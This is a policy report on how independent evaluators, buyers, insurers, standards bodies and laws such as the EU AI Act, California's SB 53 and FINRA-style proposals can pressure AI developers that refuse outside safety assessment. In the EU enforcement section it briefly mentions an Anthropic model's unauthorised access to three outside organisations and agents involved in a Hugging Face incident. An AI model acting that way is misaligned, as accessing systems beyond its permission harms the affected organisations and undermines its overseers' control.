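Two projects now score AI companies whether or not they cooperate. The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collects public documents, news reports and benchmark results for seven independent experts, who grade the companies. It also sends each company a 35-question survey. If a company doesn't answer, the experts grade it on the public evidence. Answering the survey is itself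 one of the indicators, so not answering also slightly lowers a company's grade directly.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai responded this time. xAI did not respond, for the first time since the first edition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) confirms that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond either.

The other project measures disclosure rather than safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each kind of information a company makes public, such as the energy it used in training or its policy on legal action against researchers. Wan, Klyman and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit reports, and seven did. They wrote the reports themselves for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, with help from an AI agent that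 searched for public information. On average, for each company, the agent found information the human team had missed on 13 indicators and missed information the team had found on eight.

The table covers the nine companies in the safety index.

| Company | Answered the 2026 safety survey | Safety score (out of 4.3) | Submitted a 2025 transparency report | Transparency score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
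| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | No | 46 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | Yes | 35 |
| Google | Yes | 2.01 | Yes | 41 |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | Yes | 31 |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | No | Not scored |
| Alibaba | No | 0.87 | No | 26 |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | No | 14 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | No | 32 |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | No | 18 |

The four companies that ignored the safety survey have the four lowest safety scores, as the joining model predicts. But the scoring method would produce some of this gap even if all nine companies were equally safe, because experts can't give credit for precautions they don't know about. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Disclosing little can also help a company. On whistleblowing, some experts found little to assess at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there.

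A reluctant developer can sometimes avoid a low score on the transparency index by not taking part. A scorecard puts pressure on such developers only if its makers score them anyway. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Stability AI did not reply, and 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. None of the nine got a score. One company explained that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Microsoft and Nvidia avoided a possible low score by refusing, but xAI also refused and was still scored, coming joint last.

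The best evidence that scores change behaviour comes from the transparency index's second edition. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The index clearly prompted these disclosures, since they first appeared in reports that the companies wrote for it. But most of the disclosures were easy for companies to make, and the effect did not last. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

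The average score also fell in 2025, to 41, partly because the team made the marking stricter by replacing more than half of the indicators and tightening others. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

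The safety index has a weaker record. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the institute announced that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the next edition, partly because it had published a fuller safety framework. But American state laws and European rules were about to require more documentation anyway, so Meta might have published the framework regardless of its grade. Over the same period Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous, so the prospect of a bad grade was evidently not enough to make them keep those promises.

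A company can also attack the grader. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that xAI responded to the December grades with "Legacy media lies", apparently an automatic reply. A more reasonable complaint is that the safety index grades companies partly on a political position that the institute itself promotes. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A developer that rejects this position can dismiss the whole grade as campaigning, so an evaluator that wants its scores to embarrass sceptics would do better to leave such items out.

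Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as measurement standards, ways to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find.

### Cars, bonds and countries

Organisations in other fields have rated unwilling subjects for decades, and some of them got results.

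The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, buys cars from dealers and crashes them. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Of the first 11 luxury cars it tested, three got one of the top two ratings. Carmakers redesigned their cars in response, but some reinforced only the driver's side, the side the institute tested. In 2016 the institute ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver's-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating. It then began rating the passenger's side too.

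European carmakers complained in 1997 that the new Euro NCAP crash tests were so severe that no car could earn four stars. A Volvo earned four stars five months after the first results. The Rover 100 got one star, its sales fell, and Rover stopped making it within about a year, although the design was already 17 years old.

The ratings also correspond to safety in actual crashes. The American institute found that drivers of cars rated good in its older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Regulation and technology were changing too, so this comparison does not show that publicity caused the improvement. But the redesigns after 2012 followed the details of the test so closely that it is hard to attribute them to anything else.

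These car safety testers needed no permission because they could buy the same product as the public. An AI evaluator can buy API access in much the same way. The comparison is weaker on market pressure. A car buyer can understand a star rating, can choose another model and has a personal interest in surviving a crash. The people at risk from an AI model that helps an attacker are mostly not its customers, so they can't protect themselves by switching to a safer chatbot.

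Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, and investors paid for them. Borrowers now usually choose an agency and pay it, but agencies sometimes issue unsolicited ratings. In 1993, a Colorado school district hired two of Moody's competitors to rate its bonds. Moody's published a negative comment within hours of the start of the sale, buyers cancelled orders, and the district said it lost $769,000. A federal appeals court rejected the district's lawsuit against Moody's in 1999 because the comment was a protected opinion.

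Unsolicited ratings can therefore hurt a borrower that refuses to cooperate, which gives rating agencies an opportunity for abuse. Hannover Re, a German reinsurer, declined to pay Moody's, which kept rating it. In 2003 Moody's cut the company's debt to junk and its shares fell by about 10%, the Washington Post reported in 2004. The agencies that Hannover did pay still rated it highly. Moody's may have judged the company honestly, but an agency that sells ratings has a motive to be harsh to those who don't buy. Winnie Poon, a finance researcher, found in 2003 that unsolicited ratings tended to be lower than solicited ones, even for similar companies. Part of that difference could arise because agencies have less information about companies that don't cooperate.

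An evaluator that tests non-members without permission while selling assessments to members would face the same suspicion. Philanthropic funding avoids this problem. European law requires credit rating agencies to label unsolicited ratings and to state whether the borrower took part and whether the agency saw its internal documents. AI evaluators could voluntarily label their assessments in the same way.

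Bond ratings affect borrowers because many investors have rules against holding low-rated debt and because borrowers often issue new debt. Rating agencies also start from audited accounts, which listed companies must publish by law, while AI developers publish nothing comparable about safety.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of mostly wealthy governments that sets standards against money laundering, had no authority over countries outside it. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 jurisdictions that it considered uncooperative. It listed 23 jurisdictions in all over two years, and had removed all of them from the list by October 2006. The Philippines passed its first law against money laundering in September 2001, days before a deadline after which it faced sanctions.

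Research on the effects is mixed. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of annual output in countries on a later FATF list, which names those under increased monitoring. Robert Kudrle found in 2009 that blacklisting had no consistent effect on banking in tax havens. A country can also pass a law to get off a list and then not enforce it.

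The FATF's members told their own banks to take extra care with customers from listed countries, so a listed country risked slower and costlier access to major financial centres. No AI evaluator has members who can put similar pressure on developers. The closest equivalent would be a list that large buyers, cloud hosts and insurers agreed, for their own reasons, to take seriously.

### What buyers already require

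Governments are large customers and can refuse to buy products that no independent party has assessed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write auditing requirements into procurement, with the strictest ones for areas such as health and defence. American federal rules require much less.

In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems that affect people's rights or safety, before using it. An agency that can't see the underlying model may test it by sending queries and observing the answers. The US government, the world's largest buyer, thus accepted black-box testing, the method that uninvited evaluators use.

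A second memo, issued in December 2025, implements an order against ideological bias in AI and covers contracts for large language models. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. The memo does not require vendors to admit an outside evaluator.

A company that sells a cloud service to federal agencies normally needs authorisation under FedRAMP, a programme that relies on accredited outside assessors. In August 2025 the programme began prioritising AI chatbots. The assessors examine how well the vendor protects government data, not whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Still, FedRAMP is good evidence that companies will open their systems to outsiders when a valuable contract depends on it.

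Buyers do not always use this power for safety. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic gave up a contract with the Pentagon, which had demanded unrestricted use of the company's model. A developer that depends on government sales may face pressure to remove limits on its models as well as to prove that those limits work.

Banks in the European Union have stronger rights than American agencies. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms' contracts for technology that supports critical functions to let the firm, or a third party it appoints, inspect and audit the service. If a bank ran its fraud checks on a hosted model, it could send in an evaluator that the developer had never dealt with. The audit would cover the service's reliability and security. A developer can avoid the clause by declining such customers.

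Business customers seem to encourage openness even without such rules. Wan and colleagues found that the three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. On questions about data, labour and computing, four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the rest. These results undercut one company's stated reason for declining to take part, which was that this sort of transparency does not suit firms with business customers. But the sample is tiny, and IBM, with 95 points, accounts for much of the gap.

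### Cloud hosts and insurers

A cloud host decides which models it offers. When Microsoft added DeepSeek-R1 to its catalogue in January 2025, it said it had first tested the model's behaviour and reviewed its security. Microsoft could do this without DeepSeek's help because the weights were public. Before listing a closed model, a host could require the developer to show an independent assessment.

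Pressure from hosts would work best on small developers. Google and xAI run their own data centres and can reach customers directly. The large hosts have also invested billions of dollars in some of the developers they would be judging, and a host that turns away a popular model loses customers to a competitor.

Insurers have more experience of requiring inspections before they do business, and a few now do so for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in July 2025, sells insurance for AI agents together with a standard called AIUC-1. Companies that want the certificate must undergo outside technical testing at least quarterly. Armilla, another start-up, assesses a model before offering cover for losses caused by its poor performance. Insurers at Lloyd's of London back that cover. Both companies deal mostly with businesses that build or use AI products, and only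 indirectly with the developers of frontier models.

Larger insurers have tended to withdraw cover instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion gives a developer no reason to accept an assessment, because no assessment would restore the cover.

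Insurance also matters less to a company that can't buy enough of it. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount to settle one copyright lawsuit.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require frontier developers that sell to governments to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks. Insurers would then have a reason to examine a developer before setting a price. Two of the paper's many co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain business from such a rule. The idea may still be right, but it is only a proposal, and a developer that sells nothing to governments could ignore the insurance requirement.

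In the joining model, each of these buyers raises the cost of refusing only for developers that want its business. A developer that has plenty of other customers, or that uses its best model only internally, loses little by refusing.

### What competitors may not do together

Developers in a standards body could increase the pressure on non-members much faster by agreeing not to deal with them, but antitrust law limits how far they can go. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that wins a private antitrust lawsuit can collect three times its losses.

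A 1961 Supreme Court case about gas burners resembles the situation of AI developers. The American Gas Association tested burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. A manufacturer called Radiant Burners claimed that the association, whose members included its competitors, had refused it the seal for arbitrary reasons, and that gas companies would not supply customers who used its burner. The Court ruled that these claims, if true, described an illegal boycott.

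Google, a founder of the planned standards body SAFA, is also one of the largest cloud hosts. If the founders agreed that Google's cloud would refuse models without SAFA's approval, an excluded developer could bring a similar claim. Google would face much less legal risk if it set its own conditions without consulting the other founders.

Safety does not excuse a restraint on competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from bidding against one another on price. The society had argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition was itself bad.

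A standards body can also be liable for what its volunteers do. A volunteer official of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, who worked for the leading maker of a boiler safety device, helped prepare a letter in the society's name that implied a newcomer's device was unsafe. His company's sales staff showed the letter to customers, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable. An AI standards body that let OpenAI's staff judge a Meta model would run the same risk.

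The law still normally allows competitors to write a standard together, test products against it and publish accurate results. A customer may also decide on its own to buy only from developers that pass. A 2004 law protects standards organisations from triple damages if they are open, balance different interests, offer appeals and notify the government of their work. It does not protect the companies that take part. European guidelines similarly favour voluntary standards that anyone can help to write.

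An independent evaluator has more freedom than developers do to publicize refusals. METR does not compete with Meta, so it can publish a list of companies that refused an assessment and leave each reader to decide how to respond. It would lose some of that freedom if it coordinated a boycott among the developers it assesses.

### Whether standards protect incumbents

Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the leading laboratories a "cartel", a complaint that fits an economic theory from 1983. Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $10 billion in sales 0.01% of its revenue, but it would cost one with $10 million in sales 10%. If customers came to insist on the audit, the small developer might have to leave the market, and the large one could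 raise its prices.

Evidence from privacy law suggests that this can happen without anyone plotting it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers after Europe's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. Concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%, and Google gained most.

李 reports a different doubt about SAFA from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum. This person said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new body, which may not solve the problem. If that is true of SAFA, staying out would put non-members at a disadvantage without membership making the public much safer.

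Supporters of common standards reply that only developers of the most capable models would need the expensive assessments, and anyone who can afford to train such a model can afford an audit. The transparency index offers some support, because Writer and AI21 Labs scored about twice as high as Google or Meta despite being far smaller, but disclosure is cheaper than an audit. Training costs also fall over time, so a fixed capability threshold will eventually cover small developers too. The body would then have to raise the threshold, subsidise the assessments or accept the loss of some competitors.

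The reply about cost also doesn't help developers of open-weight models, because their problem is what a standard might require. A rule requiring developers to watch for misuse and close abusive accounts would exclude every open-weight model, however weak, because its developer can't see who runs it. Such a rule may be justified for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties. A standard based on measured abilities would be fairer for less capable models, and evaluators could check an open-weight model against it without asking its developer to join.

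## Laws that give an evaluator power over unwilling developers

A legislature can make it illegal for a developer to refuse an evaluator, whereas customers and insurers can only make refusal expensive. The law might give an evaluator the power to demand access, let a regulator send the evaluator in, or require developers to hire auditors they choose themselves.

An evaluator stops being voluntary when a developer would break the law by refusing that particular evaluator. If the European Commission appointed METR to examine a model, METR would stop being voluntary, but only for that examination. An auditor that a developer hires to satisfy a state law would still be voluntary, because the developer could usually replace it with another.

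### Where FINRA's power comes from

FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator, can't issue subpoenas. Its power over brokers depends on one paragraph of the Securities Exchange Act. According to the text on govinfo, a registered broker may not trade securities unless it belongs to a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA. The narrow exceptions cover brokers that trade only on an exchange they belong to, and trades in a few kinds of short-term debt. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, can grant others.

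FINRA's member brokers must follow its Rule 8210. *Regulatory Notice 25-11* explains that the rule lets FINRA staff demand information, take testimony, and inspect and copy a member's books. If a member refuses, FINRA can expel it, and the statute then bars it from most trading. The rule applies to records kept anywhere in the world, even if a foreign law forbids the member to hand them over.

Rule 8210 reaches members, people associated with them (such as partners and directors), and some who have left. It also covers records that someone else holds, if the member has a right to demand them. An AI body with the same rule could obtain some of a non-member's records through customers that had joined it.

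Even if SAFA adopted FINRA's Rule 8210, it could not compel Meta, which is not a member, to provide information. A member could also ignore a demand for its incident logs, because it could keep selling its models if SAFA expelled it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, adds that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA has no comparable regulator overseeing it.

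*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an oversight body for AI developers. Congress would have to make membership compulsory, give the body's rules legal force, make CAISI its government supervisor and exempt safety coordination from antitrust law. At first, the law would cover anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, an amount of computation that only a handful of models reach. The body's staff would audit developers' work from data selection to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety tests even if the developer used them only internally.

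Thomas also addresses two common objections to self-regulation, which concern funding and industry control. He estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, and proposes funding them through a charge on companies that sell computing power. Those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three seats. The government supervisor would decide which developers the rules cover, because established companies might otherwise make that decision to suit themselves.

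Some of this could start without Congress. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise industry for national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. Federal agencies could then buy only from developers that complied. Meta could still refuse to take part, but it would then lose its federal sales.

### The European Union's powers

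The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets a public authority examine an unwilling developer's model. The Act applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and calls these companies "providers". The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on such models since 2 August 2026, through a department called the AI Office.

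| Article | What the Commission may do | When it may do so |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | When it needs them to check whether a provider is complying |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to it | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When this is necessary and appropriate |
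| 101 | Fine a provider | When the provider breaks the rules, withholds access or gives false information, whether on purpose or through negligence |

A systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable models and could affect the whole EU market, such as a model helping someone develop a biological weapon. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of Thomas's threshold.

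The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for turnovers above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €15 million, more than its annual turnover, although the Commission must keep its fines proportionate.

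Article 92 of the EU AI Act comes closest to giving an outside evaluator a right of access. The Commission can request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. A separate regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026, covers how providers must grant access and how the Commission chooses experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that the consultation draft also mentioned model weights and infrastructure.

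If the Commission appointed METR to examine a Meta model, Meta would have to provide access or risk a fine, even if it objected to METR. But METR would work for the Commission, which would set the questions, and would have no right to publish Meta's secrets. METR would also have to meet the Act's requirement that experts be independent of AI developers, which could be difficult because it accepts free tokens from several of them.

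An evaluator without an appointment can still help trigger these powers. A panel of scientists that advises the Commission can send it a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, and the alert can lead to an evaluation. METR could publish worrying test results for a released model and bring them to the panel's attention. The panel and the Commission would then decide whether to act.

### What the Commission has done since August

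The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have their documents ready and, where necessary, to have appointed a representative in the EU.

The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked developers how much access they give external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. It also asked how they protect their models from theft and monitor their use after release. The Commission sent these questions to only some developers of the most advanced models because it had already been in close contact with others. It sent separate questions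 about copyright to more than 30 companies.

According to Euractiv, a developer that ignores the Commission's first request does not face an immediate fine, but the Commission can send a second request and fine the developer if it fails to answer that one.

In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents from the summer, the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, so it demanded more information, which METR can't do when a company's answers are incomplete.

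The Commission could begin formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). A Commission spokesman said in September that it could recall models in extreme cases, as reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). But as of early December, all publicly known uses of the new powers were requests for information. The Commission had announced no Article 92 evaluations or fines.

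Staffing may limit how many models the Commission can examine. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's assessment of one developer, Anthropic, took eleven weeks. The Commission's power to appoint outside experts could help if it can find enough independent ones.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the models that caused this summer's trouble. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal research model, so OpenAI could argue that it never put that model on the market and had no obligations to the Commission over it. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin,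 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach.

The Commission can answer this, at least for models that developers later release, by pointing to its July 2025 guidelines. They treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the duty to manage systemic risks lasts for the whole of that life. The case for enforcement is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, if OpenAI had already made it available in Europe. A developer has the strongest argument for refusing if it never releases its best model.

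### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It does not require an outsider to do the testing. The promise to use outside testers appears in the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice.

Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to testing it themselves. A signatory can skip the outside tests only if the new model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

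Much depends on which evaluators count as qualified and how much access they get. The European Commission has been consulting experts on qualifications and independence. The code offers three possible standards for access: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these to their three access levels, suggesting black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a large jump in capability, and white-box access when a decision to release a model depends on the results. This is their interpretation, and a signatory can argue that less access is appropriate.

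Companies that sign the code can show more easily that they comply with the Act, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta, which did not sign, has to show that its own methods meet the Act's requirements, and the Commission has warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access to their models. Meta could do all its testing in-house and argue that this is enough. If the Commission disagreed, it could send in its own experts under Article 92, and Meta could not refuse them on the ground that it had not signed the code.

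### California, New York and Illinois

The main American state laws require developers to disclose more about safety to the public and the government. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which is similar after amendments to the laws, is due to take effect in January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the most duties | Those with a model trained on more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same |
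| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who work on serious safety risks | None of its own, though general labour law applies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
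| Right of access for outside evaluators | None | None |

In California, a large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must state in its report on each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. METR can therefore reliably find out which companies use no outside evaluators, but the law gives it no way to become an evaluator at those companies. Developers may also redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security.

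Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Outside evaluators badly need this information, but the summaries do not go to METR.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect a safety employee who takes a serious concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it, but not one who takes the concern to an outside evaluator such as METR. A METR researcher working inside the developer would probably not be protected either, because the researcher is not the developer's employee.

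SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be more useful to evaluators. Suppose a developer claims in a published report that its model can't help with a certain kind of attack, and METR shows through ordinary paid access that it can. METR can't punish the developer or demand the evidence behind the claim, but the attorney general can investigate and may seek a penalty if the developer had no reasonable basis for the statement.

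Illinois goes further by requiring annual outside audits under SB 315. 虎嗅网 observes that development as well as deployment can bring a company under the law. An auditor can ask for internal records because the developer needs the audit to comply. But the developer picks the auditor, so a strict auditor may lose the contract to a lenient one. California lawmakers passed an audit requirement in 2024 in an earlier bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

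### Federal testing that is voluntary on paper

The US has no general federal law requiring developers to submit models for safety testing. CAISI relies on agreements with developers, and made the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The paper also refers to an American partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which may be a new name for CAISI.

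On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework to test advanced models before release. The White House finished the part on hacking ability by its deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, stresses that the government invites developers to take part but does not compel them.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department, acting without a testing law, imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its newly released model, Fable 5. Thomas writes that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and that both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

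CAISI is part of the same department, so its invitations are now harder to refuse. Thomas does not claim that the department was punishing Anthropic for refusing a test, so the episode doesn't prove that the tests are voluntary in name only. An October analysis in Lawfare nevertheless called the result a licensing system in practice.

The government can use this pressure to get models into its own laboratories, but private evaluators gain little from it. A developer that gives in to CAISI is still not obliged to give METR access. The pressure is also unpredictable, because no statute sets out which models must be tested, what counts as passing or how a developer can appeal.

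The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has firmer powers. It can compel companies to produce documents and testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices. According to Austin, the agency disclosed a probe of AI companies on 30 September, the morning after several of them signed the White House accord. The FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may obtain incident records that neither company would show an outsider. But it can't use this power to run a general safety inspection, and it keeps most of what it collects confidential.

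Austin also sees a danger in relying on a regulator with so much discretion. The administration approves of the companies' cooperation on safety for now, but it could use antitrust law against them if they agreed to slow down. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House task force that manages relations with the companies he is investigating.

Bills in Congress would replace some of this improvisation with written rules. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A single violation that lasted a year could cost a developer about $91 million, which could bankrupt a small company but would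 be less than 1% of sales for one with $10 billion in sales.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. METR could start work without waiting for a regulator's approval, but so could an auditor that existed mainly to please developers. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough.

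Brundage and colleagues suggest that a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could keep auditors honest without the government doing the audits itself. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They model it on the board that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the Enron scandal.

### Limits on giving public power to private bodies

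American courts limit how much government power a private body can exercise over people who haven't agreed to it. Congress therefore could not simply pass a law letting METR demand any developer's records and shut down models it disliked.

The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers and miners' representatives set maximum working hours for the whole industry, including producers that had taken no part in the negotiations. The Supreme Court struck the law down, partly because it gave some companies the power to regulate their competitors. A statute that let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write binding rules for Meta through SAFA would have the same problem.

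Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised law that let the industry's boards propose coal prices but left approval to a government commission. Courts have since tended to ask whether the private body is subordinate to a public one. Thomas would therefore have a government supervisor approve every rule his AI body writes.

FINRA ran into this limit when it tried to expel a broker called Alpine Securities through an expedited process and Alpine sued. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court ruled at an early stage of the case and did not stop FINRA from investigating Alpine or holding a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

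The decision in *Alpine* depended on the fact that an expelled broker can't stay in business. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the same reasoning would apply to an AI body whose approval developers needed before releasing a model. A developer could lose billions of dollars while it waited for a government agency to hear its appeal.

In 2020 Congress set up a private authority to write and enforce safety rules for horse racing, and courts have disagreed about whether its powers are constitutional. In 2022 the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states found the scheme unconstitutional because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress then gave the FTC that power. In 2024 the same court accepted the authority's revised power to write rules but not its power to enforce them, while another appeals court upheld both.

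In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* that a private company may calculate how much money a telephone subsidy programme needs, because the government makes the final decision. The Court then sent the horse racing cases back for the lower courts to reconsider.

The Cato Institute's division of roles suits evaluators fairly well. Private bodies could do research, write standards, test models and carry out audits. A government agency would make any decision that forces a developer to disclose something, pay a fine or withdraw a model, or would review it promptly before it took effect. METR could thus examine a developer's incident logs under American law, as long as an agency demanded them. This resembles the European arrangement, in which the Commission requests access and its appointed experts do the testing.

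More government control also brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. The Cato Institute describes this happening in securities regulation, where the SEC mostly left the exchanges to govern themselves in the 1930s, but Congress expanded the SEC's control in 1975 after failures came to light. Cato would prefer several specialised bodies to one FINRA for AI, with each body under an agency that knows the subject. A body for biological risks, for example, would answer to the health department. That might make supervision quicker, but developers would look for the most lenient body, and a model that can both hack and design pathogens would have to satisfy two.

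A law like Illinois's mostly avoids the constitutional problem. The state requires developers to have an audit and punishes those that fail to arrange one. The auditor needs only the access its contract provides, so the legislature has given it no power over anyone. The drawback is that the developer still chooses its auditor.

### A foreign developer with no local office

All these laws work best on companies with offices, customers and bank accounts in the place that passed them. For example, they work less well on a developer in Hangzhou that posts a model's weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download but sells nothing abroad and has no staff or property outside China.

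| Law or proposal | Would it cover this developer? | What could make the developer comply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, because a free release in the EU can count as putting a model on the market | Fines, though they would be hard to collect, or the loss of the EU market |
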